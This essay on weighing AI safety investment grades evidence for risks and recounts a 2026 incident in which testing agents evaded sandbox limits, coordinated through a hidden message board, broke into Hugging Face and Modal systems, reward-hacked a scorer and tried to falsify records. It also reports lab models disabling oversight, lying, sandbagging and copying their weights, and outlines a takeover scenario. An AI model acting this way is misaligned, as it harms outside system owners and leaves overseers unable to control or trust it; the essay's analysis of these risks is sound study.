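# Telling feasible from hypothetical technology when deciding whether to invest in AI safety

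## What has to be decided, and the words needed to decide it

AI safety is the work of keeping AI systems from causing harm, whether through misuse or malfunction. Much of this work deals with systems already in use. Some of it deals with systems that nobody has built, which may arrive in a few years, in several decades, or never. People propose to use money, time or legal authority now to protect against these future systems. Whether to do this now or wait is a practical question that takes different forms for different people.

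A funder, such as a foundation or a government research council, has a fixed budget. Money it spends on studying how people could supervise machines more capable than themselves cannot go to hospitals or to stopping harms that AI causes today. The research will have been of little use if such machines are never built, but if they are built soon and the research takes ten years, a funder who waited will have started too late for it to be finished in time.

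A developer faces the question when a new product is ready for release. In 2025, several AI companies tested new models and could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that more than 100 experts worked on. The companies had no proof that the models would give such help, but they added safeguards when they released them. Safeguards take time and money, so a company that adds them may lose customers to rivals that don't.

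Legislators have to write rules that will still make sense for AI systems engineers have not yet designed. Bengio and colleagues pick out two choices: how to support the development of reliable tests and protective methods, and whether to set rules on the access and permissions that AI systems may have in different settings. Banning AI from the control room of a power grid, for example, gives up any benefits it would have brought there, while allowing it raises the risk if the safeguards turn out to be poor. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting early, which may produce useless measures, and waiting for proof, which may mean acting too late.

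"Investing in safety" covers a good deal more than research grants. It includes:

- research, for instance into the inner workings of AI models or into ways of keeping them responsive to human oversight;
- testing before release, such as an uplift study, which compares how well people perform a task with a model's help and without it;
- monitoring after release, including reports of incidents;
- standing institutions, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, that keep expert staff in place between one alarm and the next;
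- legal duties, such as a duty to submit to an outside audit;
- restrictions on what a developer may build or where a customer may use it.

The question "should we invest in AI safety?" combines several decisions that affect different people. A research grant is paid for by the funder and ends when the money runs out. A restriction also harms everyone who would have benefited from the restricted product, and a law can stay in force after the reasons for passing it no longer apply. So a person can, without contradiction, favour research on a distant danger and oppose a restriction justified by the same danger.

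### Is the system real, and is the harm real?

Two pairs of words keep the discussion straight. "Demonstrated" and "speculative" describe risks. "Hypothetical" and "feasible" describe systems.

A risk is demonstrated if people have observed its harm, or the behaviour that leads to it, in existing systems, even if nobody knows how large the risk is. For example, people use image generators to make sexual pictures of others without their consent. Bengio and colleagues count this abuse as well documented, although systematic data on how common and how severe it is remain limited.

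A speculative risk depends on a capability, behaviour or use that nobody has yet observed. "Speculative" describes the state of the evidence, not how likely the harm is. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, and either may turn out to be high or low for a speculative risk.

A hypothetical system is one that somebody has described but nobody has built. A feasible system is an unbuilt one that people could build by a route they can state from present knowledge. Everyday speech blurs the two, because people who say "that's purely hypothetical" usually mean "that won't happen". A bridge on a drawing board is hypothetical, but it is also feasible, because engineers can specify the steel, the foundations and the order of the work. A perpetual-motion machine, which would do work forever with no supply of energy, is also hypothetical, but nobody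 will ever be able to build one. Since both are hypothetical, a funder can't use that label to decide which one to prepare for.

Some systems fall in between. No law of nature rules them out, but nobody can yet describe how to build them. Much of the argument about advanced AI is over whether a given system belongs in this group or with the bridge.

Whether a system exists and whether its harm has appeared are separate questions. In the biological-weapons case, the models existed and the companies could test them, but the tests left open whether the models could give a novice meaningful help. Bengio and colleagues add that it remains hard to judge how far material barriers, such as getting the right supplies, still hold back someone who has the instructions. This was an existing system with a speculative risk, so it was a mistake either to dismiss the worry as science fiction or to announce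 that the danger had already arrived.

Nobody can observe harm from a system that hasn't been built, so any risk specific to that system is speculative. Evidence from existing systems may still bear on the risk, sometimes heavily, just as the designers of a long bridge learn a lot from shorter ones. But anyone who uses that evidence has to support the claim that what happened in the existing system will happen in the new one.

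### Three kinds of possibility

People who disagree about future technology often use "possible" in different senses without noticing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) opens with ten ordinary claims about what must or cannot be the case, which hold for quite different reasons. Three of them are enough here.

Something is logically possible, on the standard definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if it is consistent with the laws of logic. A married bachelor is logically impossible because "bachelor" means an unmarried man, so the description contradicts itself. Logical possibility is a very weak test. Most machines people have imagined pass it, including the perpetual-motion machine.

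Nothing can travel faster than light, so a faster-than-light spaceship is physically impossible. The laws of nature rule it out, even though a story about one need not contradict itself.

No one can travel from London to New York in under an hour, because nobody has built a vehicle that can take off from one city and land passengers in the other that quickly. The speed is physically possible, since a spacecraft in low orbit covers the same distance in about twelve minutes. The limit is therefore technical, meaning that it is a limit on what people can build.

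The gap between physical and technical possibility matters most for decisions about safety. In *If and Then*, the philosopher and historian of science Nordmann (2007) defines physical possibility as whatever does not outright contradict the laws of nature, and technical possibility as whatever humans can build. He makes this distinction while criticizing ethicists who begin with "if this were built" and end up treating the technology as on its way.

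Nordmann takes a related example from Alasdair Urquhart, who had objected to far-fetched thought experiments in the philosophy of mind. Urquhart considers a machine that succeeds at the imitation game, Alan Turing's test in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He points out that such a machine can exist "in the purely mathematical sense" even if nobody could build it. For example, a program could work by looking up a sensible reply in a table of every possible conversation. The table is easy to define, but if a conversation runs to 1,000 characters and each character is one of 30 symbols, it needs 30<sup>1000</sup> entries, or about 10<sup>1477</sup>. The observable universe has only around 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Proving that a machine exists mathematically therefore doesn't settle whether anyone could build it, though a different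 machine might pass the test using far fewer resources.

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and take "nobody can build it" to mean that nobody ever will, when it may only mean that nobody can with present tools. A technical limit can disappear within a few years, whereas a physical limit stays for as long as our physics is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality* notes that people use "physically possible" in several senses, including possible in physical theory and possible with technology. Because these are easily confused, the definition of a feasible system above requires a route. Anyone who claims that a system is feasible should explain how people would get from what they have to what they want, so that others can check the steps.

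### Safety learned from use and safety designed in advance

Safety work comes in two forms, which rely on very different evidence. Operational safety deals with technology already in use. People record the accidents, change the design or the rules, and see whether the accident rate falls. Development safety deals with technology that people have not yet built or released. With no accident record to learn from, designers rely on theoretical models of how harm could occur and on small trials before general use. For example, new drugs now go through multi-stage trials before sale, whereas a century ago companies sold them with little or no testing.

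*Draft for comment*, a draft essay on the philosophy of safety for the site The Roots of Progress, argues that much past progress in safety was reactive: people worked out what had gone wrong after accidents had already killed someone. The essay calls for more effort to anticipate dangers as technology grows more powerful, but grants that theory has limits. When X-rays were new, for example, no one guessed that something they couldn't see or feel might harm their health.

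*Safety III* (2026), a paper on safety engineering, argues that every industry has always put its main emphasis on preventing losses rather than analyzing them afterward. Hospitals, for instance, do not wait for a crisis before they set up infection control. The point is fair, but the example concerns hazards that hospital staff already know about, largely from earlier infections. The record of hospitals is therefore weaker evidence of how well people guard against a system that has never run.

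There is a serious case for relying on experience wherever possible. In the discussion below *Draft for comment*, one commenter quotes Aaron Wildavsky, who wrote several books on risk. Wildavsky argued that societies become safer through trial and error, because if no one may try anything until its outcome is known, no one can try anything at all, and the hazards that new methods would have reduced continue to do damage. A reply largely accepts this but makes an exception for catastrophic risks, where an error would be too harmful to accept, and existential ones, where nobody would be left to learn from it.

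The two positions differ mainly over whether people could recover from the first serious failure. A bank that loses money to a new kind of fraud can compensate its customers and fix the weakness, so trial and error works fairly well. If the first failure would be final, safety work is useful only if people finish it beforehand. Even then, Wildavsky's objection partly holds, because people who plan without experience may guard against the wrong thing.

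AI poses a particular difficulty because the small trials are less informative than one would like. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world. They also report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed until after release if a model behaves better when tested.

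### Three kinds of system and three claims

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs such as text or images, and today it has usually learned to do so from large amounts of data. A frontier model is a particularly capable one. Bengio and colleagues define frontier AI as AI that "matches or exceeds the capabilities of today's most advanced AI". This definition includes both the best existing models and next year's better ones, which are still hypothetical, so a rule about "frontier models" covers both unless its drafters say otherwise.

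An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, with little or no human oversight. It can use tools, create files, act on the web or hand tasks to other agents. Because an agent can act directly, instead of giving advice for someone to act on as a chatbot does, people have less time to step in before a mistake does damage.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks, such as analysing data, writing and programming. Bengio and colleagues class it as hypothetical. People can easily disagree about what counts as "almost all", because AI systems have uneven abilities. They can excel at hard mathematics problems but fail to count the objects in a picture.

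The tests for deciding whether to invest are easier to follow with definite claims to try them on. These three involve different systems and different harms:

- Claim A: people use AI to commit fraud.
- Claim B: AI agents enter outside computer systems without authorisation.
- Claim C: people lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves.

Claim A can be true even if the technology has no fault. A program that imitates a voice perfectly is working as its makers intended, and its accuracy makes it useful to a swindler. Claim B is about what the agent does, and "outside" means that the computer system belongs to someone who has not given permission.

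Claim C needs the most care. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and that regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. A chatbot that insults a customer does not qualify, because its owner can switch it off. The claim also excludes what Bengio and colleagues call passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that their own control weakens. "More capable" does not have to mean AGI. The abilities Bengio and colleagues connect with loss of control include evading oversight, carrying out long-term plans and preventing countermeasures. A system could in principle surpass people at these and still be poor at other cognitive tasks.

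The first steps in assessing any such claim are to classify the risk by the evidence for it, ask whether the system could be built, and estimate when it could arrive and whether the safety work can wait. The next steps are to compare the system with past technologies and check that hopes and fears have been held to the same standard of proof. The last step is to decide how much to spend and on which measures.

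## Sorting a risk by the evidence for it

Most claims about AI risk have several parts, and the evidence for one part can be far better than the evidence for another. People miss these differences when they argue over whether a risk is "real" as though the answer had to be yes or no. It helps to grade the evidence for each part before grading the whole claim.

### The four parts of a claim

Bengio and colleagues name three things that would need to be present before people lost control of AI systems. The systems would need the capability to undermine human control, a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and a deployment environment that gave them the opening. The same division works for most other claims about AI if one adds the harm that follows. A claim then raises four questions:

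- Capability: can the system do it?
- Tendency: does it do so, or is it likely to?
- Opportunity: does it have the access and permissions it would need?
- Harm: if it does it, who suffers, and how badly?

The answers can differ widely. A locksmith can open most front doors, but that alone is no reason to expect a burglary. An agent that can rent cloud computers has opportunities to cause harm that a customer-service chatbot lacks, even if the same model runs both. When people misuse AI, as in claim A, the tendency to cause harm lies with the user rather than the machine.

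### Six grades of evidence

The evidence for each part falls into one of six grades, which run from strongest to weakest:

1. **Harm recorded in use.** The harm has happened to someone outside an experiment. For example, a company has lost money to a caller with a cloned voice.
2. **Behaviour seen in real systems.** The system has done the worrying thing outside a laboratory, but nobody has traced serious harm to it. An early version of one leading chatbot told a user that it could blackmail and hack them, and as far as anyone knows it did neither.
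3. **Behaviour seen only in tests.** In one laboratory study, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers a model learns in training) to new servers.
4. **Extrapolation from a trend.** Agents can complete longer tasks than they could a year ago, so they may soon complete much longer ones.
5. **Argument from theory.** A system that is pursuing a goal has a reason to resist being switched off, since it can't reach the goal once it is off.
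6. **Bare conceivability.** Someone can describe the event without contradicting themselves, but offers no mechanism.

A risk in the top two grades counts as demonstrated. Behaviour seen only in tests is a borderline case, because a real system behaved that way, but under conditions that people may have designed to produce the behaviour. Whether the risk counts as demonstrated then depends largely on how closely those conditions resemble ordinary use.

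A claim that depends on several parts is no better supported than the weakest of them, because two things can't be more likely to happen together than the less likely one is to happen alone. The probability of the whole claim may be well below that of its weakest part. If four independent parts each have a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or about 66%.

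Weak evidence for a step weakens the claim less when that step is not necessary. Suppose an agent that wanted more computing power could rent it, steal it or persuade someone to provide it. Poor evidence that it could steal computers would not weaken the claim much if there were good evidence that it could rent them. One well-documented case of the harm shows that all four parts can occur together, because the harm requires the capability, the tendency and the opportunity.

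A grade describes the kind of evidence, not its quality. An engineer's calculation that a bridge will collapse under a certain load is an argument from theory, but it deserves more trust than a dozen sloppy experiments. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) counts modelling, simulation and historical comparison as evidence alongside observed harm. When a claim has a low grade, readers should ask how good the argument is and what observation would raise the grade.

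### Fraud: certain to exist, hard to measure

Claim A, that people use AI to commit fraud, gets the top grade. Bengio and colleagues report documented cases of executives authorising transfers of millions to fraudsters, and of ordinary people sending smaller sums to someone posing as a loved one. There is also strong separate evidence for the capability itself. In one study, listeners mistook AI-generated voices for the real speakers 80% of the time.

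The top grade isn't enough to decide how much to spend on a risk. Most of the evidence comes from incident databases and journalists' investigations, which collect cases without measuring how common they are. Victims and companies often keep quiet out of embarrassment. A count of AI-enabled frauds also doesn't show how many the same criminals would have carried out with an ordinary telephone call. A bank setting its security budget knows that the risk exists but has only a rough idea of its size, so it would benefit from paying for better figures as well as better defences.

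### How expert reviewers have sorted the risks

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), to which 96 experts contributed, sorted risks into two groups by the evidence for them. It described several harms as "already well established": scams, non-consensual sexual images, child sexual abuse material, biased or unreliable outputs, and privacy violations. For other risks, including large effects on the labour market, AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, it described the evidence as "gradually emerging". Experts interpreted the evidence for this second group very differently. Some expected such risks to be decades away, while others expected society-wide harm within a few years.

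One item had moved by the 2026 edition, in which Bengio and colleagues report that criminal groups and state-associated attackers are using general-purpose AI in their operations. In these cases a person chooses the target and tells the AI to help, whereas in claim B the agent enters somebody's system without being asked.

Loss of control remained much more hypothetical. Bengio and colleagues concluded that the systems of the time showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. In laboratories, models had disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. They had also scored lower than usual on capability tests after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions on their use. But when models behaved in these ways, they usually failed at something basic or the researchers caught them. Agents reliably failed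 at longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not cope with unexpected obstacles. Loss of control would require a system to combine several of these abilities over a long period in the real world, which Bengio and colleagues judged that no system could yet do.

There is little detailed work on how a loss of control over AI would unfold. Nobody has established how capable a model must be before its developer should have to take precautions, and even an agreed threshold would be hard to apply, because capabilities may combine in ways that researchers don't yet understand. Above all, there isn't enough evidence to tell whether the behaviour of today's models would scale up into a loss of control later. Some experts think outcomes as bad as human extinction are plausible, while others think AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous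 behaviour in time.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in the Singapore Consensus, a set of research priorities drawn up with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They list experiments on autonomous replication, resistance to shutdown and agents that improve their own supporting software. In their view, the results are early evidence about "specific component capabilities" and do not show that current systems can cause full loss of control. They still consider the experiments progress, because researchers can now measure how an ability appears under a particular model, task and budget instead of relying only on imagined scenarios. They also cite Casper and colleagues' warning that waiting for clear evidence can lead people to systematically neglect some risks.

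Distinguishing the components from the whole applies the weakest-part rule. A car maker that has tested an engine, a gearbox and brakes has learned a lot, but it hasn't yet shown that the car drives.

### Claim B moves up the scale

Bengio and colleagues used material published before December 2025, and the Singapore contributors met in May 2026, so both groups' evidence predates the most informative event so far. Claim B still rested mostly on tests in May 2026 and reached the top grade that July.

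OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The company meant the agents to work separately and without access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both restrictions, communicated through a shared internal service, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main events ran as follows:

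- **May and June:** during training, agents find ways to leave one another messages and to reach the internet.
- **5 July:** after an outage, OpenAI's security team opens an incident. Its repairs happen to wipe the message board, and testing resumes.
- **8 July:** agents set up a new message board.
- **9 July:** an agent takes over part of an outside customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing company.
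- **11 and 12 July:** agents get into Hugging Face's servers and extend their access.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face publicly discloses an intrusion.
- **19 and 20 July:** an alert leads OpenAI to the agents' activity, and the company connects it to Hugging Face.
- **21 July:** OpenAI discloses its involvement.

The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also copied some private test material into a public dataset. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data.

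OpenAI had an obvious interest in how these events were described, so the outside investigation matters. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Greenblatt came from a second organisation, Redwood Research. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from an internal research model, but roughly 5% came from another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the behaviour was not limited to one model.

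The investigation was independent but narrow. The investigators took no payment from OpenAI and read about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought, the text a model writes while working out what to do. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Greenblatt adds that they did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the intrusion extended, or whether OpenAI's planned repairs would be adequate. The figures for agents and motives therefore have outside support, but the account of the earlier and later weeks rests largely on OpenAI's word.

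The agents' motives were hard to establish. On 29 July, Fortune (2026) described them as searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. Four weeks later, Greenblatt reported that the agents had already worked out a general way of cheating within hours. They wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained this way, and they most often joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI's account still gives the search for solutions online as a primary cause. In both versions, the agents were trying to get a high score by improper means, which researchers call reward hacking. But the versions suggest different remedies, since hiding the answers would do little to stop an agent that already has them and wants to deceive the scorer.

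It is still clear that AI agents entered outside computer systems without authorisation, that nobody told them to, and that the owners of those systems were harmed. The evidence doesn't establish how often agents do this, or whether the agents customers use would do it under normal safeguards.

The episode also shows that evidence can exist without reaching the people who need it. OpenAI acknowledges that an internal team had seen forbidden internet access and message-board activity in late May, but that the leaders handling the 5 July incident did not know how significant the agents' communication was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. If the right people had shared what they knew, anyone grading claim B inside OpenAI in June could have graded it higher than outsiders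 did.

### What the incident means for loss of control

For days, OpenAI's agents did things that nobody at the company wanted, and the company did not notice. That is a loss of control in the everyday sense, but the definition used here also requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. The incident did not come close to that, since OpenAI found the activity, locked away the main model's weights and delayed some training.

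In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) uses the same definition to separate cases where recovery is extremely costly from those where it is impossible. Among the costly cases, he distinguishes adversarial loss of control, in which an AI system intentionally undermines human control, from accidental loss of control, which arises from the wider arrangement, such as many agents coordinating faster than people can oversee them. His scale of responses runs from measures such as isolating the system and switching it off automatically to shutting down power supplies and accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. July's events were a small incident by comparison, with features of both adversarial and accidental loss of control, because the agents deliberately evaded restrictions and much of their effectiveness came from coordination that nobody had planned.

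The incident strengthens the evidence for some parts of claim C. Before July, the best evidence that agents would evade oversight to reach a goal came from experiments. Now there is a case involving real companies' systems, in which agents worked on a joint project for days and divided the work among themselves. That weakens the earlier judgement that models could not combine such abilities outside a laboratory. The incident is also evidence about what agents tend to do. In its chain of thought, one agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and then weighed this against the goal of finding a solution, so ignorance of the rules can't explain its behaviour.

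Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, draws a much stronger conclusion from the incident. Writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she says that, compared with the reward hacking known six months earlier, it feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The earlier cases involved single agents that altered a test or peeked at an answer file. This one involved more than 1,000 agents working on long projects, which took risks for one another's benefit and tried to falsify the records of what they had done. She argues that another jump of the same size could lead agents to try to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. Those agents could recruit newer models, compromise the company's monitoring and, as the company handed more of its work to AI, take control of its operations. They could later gain power over governments and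 armed forces that had come to depend on the company's systems.

Cotra's argument deserves attention because she had read the transcripts, and she says she had been wrong about the incident in five respects before reading them. Still, the grade of evidence differs from step to step. The first step extrapolates from very few data points, namely the reward hacking of early 2026 and the attack in July. The later steps are arguments from theory, since nobody has observed agents compromising one generation of monitoring after another or recruiting their successors. One commenter on her essay pointed out that most of the ways an AI might seize physical power would not be available within six months. Another took her to be predicting only a hidden group of agents on that timescale, with the takeover coming later. A third doubted that "rogue agency" was the right description, because a system trying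 very hard to finish a task may find communication and concealment useful without any wider ambition.

That last objection is a good one about motives. The agents were trying to get a good score, and Greenblatt found that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The objection is less reassuring about consequences. If concealment helps an agent get a good score in a test, it may also help with many other goals, and the owner of a server is no better off because the intruder had no wider ambition. Cotra notes that the agents' methods for fooling the scorer also affected records that people might read. The investigators also could not rule out that the agents altered the stored logs after 13 July.

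According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to examine whether an agent would have been willing to do something worse under different circumstances. Researchers could test this experimentally, and an answer would add much more to the evidence on tendency than further argument about what July's agents "really" wanted.

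The grades for the three claims, part by part, then come out as follows:

| | A: fraud | B: unauthorised entry | C: loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Harm recorded in use | Harm recorded in use | Some components seen in real systems; the full set only extrapolated |
| Tendency | Supplied by the fraudster | Seen in real systems | Evading restrictions seen in real systems; holding on to power argued from theory |
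| Opportunity | Harm recorded in use | Recorded, under reduced safeguards | Partly seen, inside one AI company |
| Harm | Recorded, size unknown | Recorded, limited | Argued from theory |
| Whole claim | Harm recorded in use | Harm recorded in use | Argument from theory |

Claim C keeps its low grade because of its weakest necessary part, which is that people would try to regain control and find it extremely difficult or impossible. Nothing like that has happened, and there is no series of smaller cases, each harder to reverse than the last, that would suggest a trend.

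### Taking a contrived test for ordinary behaviour

Two opposite mistakes are especially common when people grade evidence. One is to hear that a model did something alarming in a laboratory and conclude that models regularly do it in ordinary use.

In one experiment, models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism after researchers gave them a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs". The result is good evidence of capability, because a model that can't disable the mechanism won't do so whatever it is told. It is much weaker evidence of tendency, because the instruction gave the models much of their motive.

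To estimate from a test how often a model will behave a certain way in ordinary use, one also needs to know how often the test's conditions occur there. Suppose, for illustration, that a model disables its monitoring in 40% of runs when told to succeed at all costs, and never otherwise. If one user in 10,000 gives an instruction like that, the rate in ordinary use is 0.4 × 0.0001, or 4 in 100,000. Saying that "AI disables its monitoring 40% of the time" would overstate the rate by a factor of 10,000. But if people give the model ten million tasks a day, it will still disable its monitoring 400 times a day. The contrived test may therefore have found a real problem even though it gives a poor picture of typical behaviour.

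Extreme conditions can also arise when researchers haven't written them into the instructions. In the test behind the July incident, OpenAI found 198 tasks out of 898 that none of its models had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Nobody had told the agents to succeed no matter what, but giving them tasks they couldn't do and no good way to give up had much the same effect. Ordinary work contains impossible tasks too, such as recovering a file that no longer exists.

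The July incident needs the same care because it was also partly contrived. The agents' task was to break into software, the safeguards were weaker than those on OpenAI's public products, and the main model was never intended for release. The incident therefore doesn't show that an agent booking a holiday is likely to attack the airline. OpenAI (2026) also claims in its technical report that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. That may be true, but the outside investigators did not check it. Still, the incident was more than a test, because Hugging Face had not agreed to take part and its servers were real.

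### Taking a clean record for safety

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a system is safe because nothing has gone wrong so far. How much reassurance a clean record gives depends on the number of trials, and a few trials give surprisingly little.

Suppose that a system fails with probability p each time it runs. The chance that it gets through one trial is 1 − p, and the chance that it gets through n independent trials is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To find the largest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance equal to 5% and solve for p:

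(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

For nine trials this gives 1 − 0.05<sup>1/9</sup>, or about 28%. Statisticians call this the 95% upper bound. If the true failure rate were higher than 28%, nine successes in a row would happen less than 5% of the time.

The 28% figure is an upper bound on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. Nor does it quite mean that there is a 95% chance of the rate being lower, because that probability depends on what one believed beforehand. Someone who started out regarding every failure rate as equally likely would, after nine successes, be 95% sure that the rate was below about 26%.

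The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions when NASA launched it on 28 January 1986. It broke apart 73 seconds into its tenth flight, killing all seven people on board. A system that fails on average once in ten flights has a 39% chance of completing nine without a failure, so NASA could not have known from Challenger's record whether the risk was that high or far lower. Including the whole fleet's 24 successful missions before the accident only lowers the upper bound on the failure rate to about 12%. Over the whole programme, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1.5%.

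The most important assumption in the calculation is that the next trial will be like the earlier ones. Challenger's last flight broke that assumption. The morning was much colder than at any previous launch, so the nine earlier flights in milder weather were little evidence of how safe this one would be. The cold stiffened the rubber seals in a joint of one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through the joint.

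A second assumption is that the record contains all the relevant information. Seals had come back damaged from several earlier shuttle flights, and a tally that recorded those flights only as successes left out the best warning available. OpenAI's agents had likewise been exchanging forbidden messages for weeks before they attacked anyone else's servers, so a count of outside break-ins at the end of June would have been zero.

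The trials must also be independent. Bringing the upper bound below 1% takes 299 clean trials, and bringing it below one in 1,000 takes nearly 3,000. A company can run thousands of copies of an agent overnight, but those runs aren't independent, because copies of one model share the same flaws and, if they can communicate, one copy's bad idea may spread to the rest. The 1,200 agents on the message board were in many respects closer to a single trial than to 1,200.

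Models pose a problem that rockets don't, because they are increasingly able to tell a test from real use. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues describe how Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, examined Anthropic's model Claude 4.6. Apollo concluded that its results could not provide reliable evidence about how well the model's behaviour matched its makers' intentions, because the model so often said that it seemed to be in a test. More generally, a model may be capable of worse behaviour than testers find. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's tests reportedly failed to reveal how excessively its GPT-4o model flattered and agreed with people, and the model went on to affirm some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm.

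The clean-record argument works for claim C only if the record comes from systems that surpass people at the abilities needed to escape control. People sometimes cite the decades in which nobody has lost control of AI, but by Bengio and colleagues' account no such system has existed yet, so the number of trials, n, is zero. With n = 0, (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> equals 1 whatever the failure rate p, so the record is as compatible with a failure rate of nearly 100% as with one of nearly zero.

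## Testing whether the system could be built

Claim C has no track record to go on, so the next step is to ask whether anyone could build a system that surpasses people at escaping control. Six questions help with this, and they work for any unbuilt technology:

1. Does the system conflict with a known law of nature or a mathematical proof? If so, nobody can build it as described, and there is no point in going on unless someone changes the description.
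2. Is there an existence proof, meaning a working example of the capability? Birds proved that things heavier than air could fly. The lack of an example proves little, because no animal uses radio and people built radios anyway.
3. Can anyone name a route from existing parts to the finished system?
4. Which steps on the route lack a known method? A step that only needs money is much less of an obstacle than one that nobody knows how to take.
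5. Is anyone able to take those steps, and paid to do it? If not, the system may still be possible, but it is unlikely to appear soon.
6. Does the harm need the unbuilt system at all, or would a narrower existing one be enough?

It makes sense to start with the last question when time is short, because answering it can make the others unnecessary. Fraudsters already use voice-cloning programs, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were existing models, so claims A and B don't depend on anything that hasn't been built.

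Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* applies the same reasoning to larger harms. An expert who wanted to develop a new biological weapon would need a model with strong biological abilities, but it could be poor at everything else. AI has progressed unevenly so far, so Transformer expects the first society-wide harms to come from systems superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre elsewhere. If that is right, someone who thinks AGI is impossible still has reason to fund protection against these harms.

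### What it takes to show that something is possible

People often argue about the first question as though every idea were either possible or impossible. The philosopher Gregor Betz, who was writing mainly about climate forecasts, added a class for ideas whose status nobody has settled. Betz (2010), in *What's the worst case?*, deals with situations in which forecasters can't give reliable probabilities and can only say what might happen. A described event then belongs to one of three classes:

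- shown to be possible, because it is consistent with what we know;
- shown to be impossible, because it is inconsistent with what we know;
- merely stated, because someone has described it but nobody has shown either.

Without the last class, a forecaster has to choose between two bad rules. The first, which Betz calls modal inductivism, counts only what someone has shown to be possible, so it leaves out dangers nobody has studied yet. The second, modal falsificationism, counts everything nobody has refuted, so it lets in any story that is vague enough. The second rule still influences ordinary usage, and in *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science*, Katzav (2025) criticises the standard view that a claim is possible if nobody recognises that existing knowledge excludes it.

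Betz (2016) explains in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making* that showing an event is possible establishes only that it is consistent with background knowledge, not that it will happen. Showing that an event is impossible does establish that it won't happen, provided that the background knowledge is correct.

The climate scientist Judith Curry uses Betz's scheme to assess worst cases. Curry (2019) recommends checking each step in a scenario that leads to an extreme outcome, and repeating the check as knowledge changes. She also argues that the merely stated possibilities may be the most informative for managing risk, even though they have the weakest support. But she classes a scenario as "borderline impossible" when experts seriously disagree about whether it could happen. That rule would work badly for AI, because disagreement among experts may just mean that nobody knows,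 not that the danger is nearly impossible.

### Reasoning about machines nobody has built

Engineers can sometimes work out what a machine would do long before anyone can make it. The engineer Eric Drexler named this exploratory engineering. It is limited by the known laws of physics but not by the tools in today's laboratories. *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2014) gives several examples. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman argued that the laws of physics should allow all 24 volumes of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to be written on the head of a pin, and in 2007 Israeli scientists printed the whole Hebrew Bible on an even smaller area. Alan Turing described what mechanical computers could and couldn't do several years before anyone worked out how to build them.

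These examples are all successes, so they show that the method can work without showing how often it does.

Muehlhauser and Hibbard apply the method to AI through AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every universe that a computer program could generate and treats the simpler ones as more likely. Each extra bit in a universe's program halves its starting weight, so a universe whose program is ten bits longer starts out 1,024 times less likely. AIXI then adjusts the weights to fit what it observes and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

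AIXI fails the first of the six questions because mathematicians have proved that no computer can carry out the full calculation. Muehlhauser and Hibbard therefore turn to versions that assume the environment contains a finite amount of information. A computer could in principle run these versions, so changing the description of an idea can mean that a proof of impossibility no longer applies to it.

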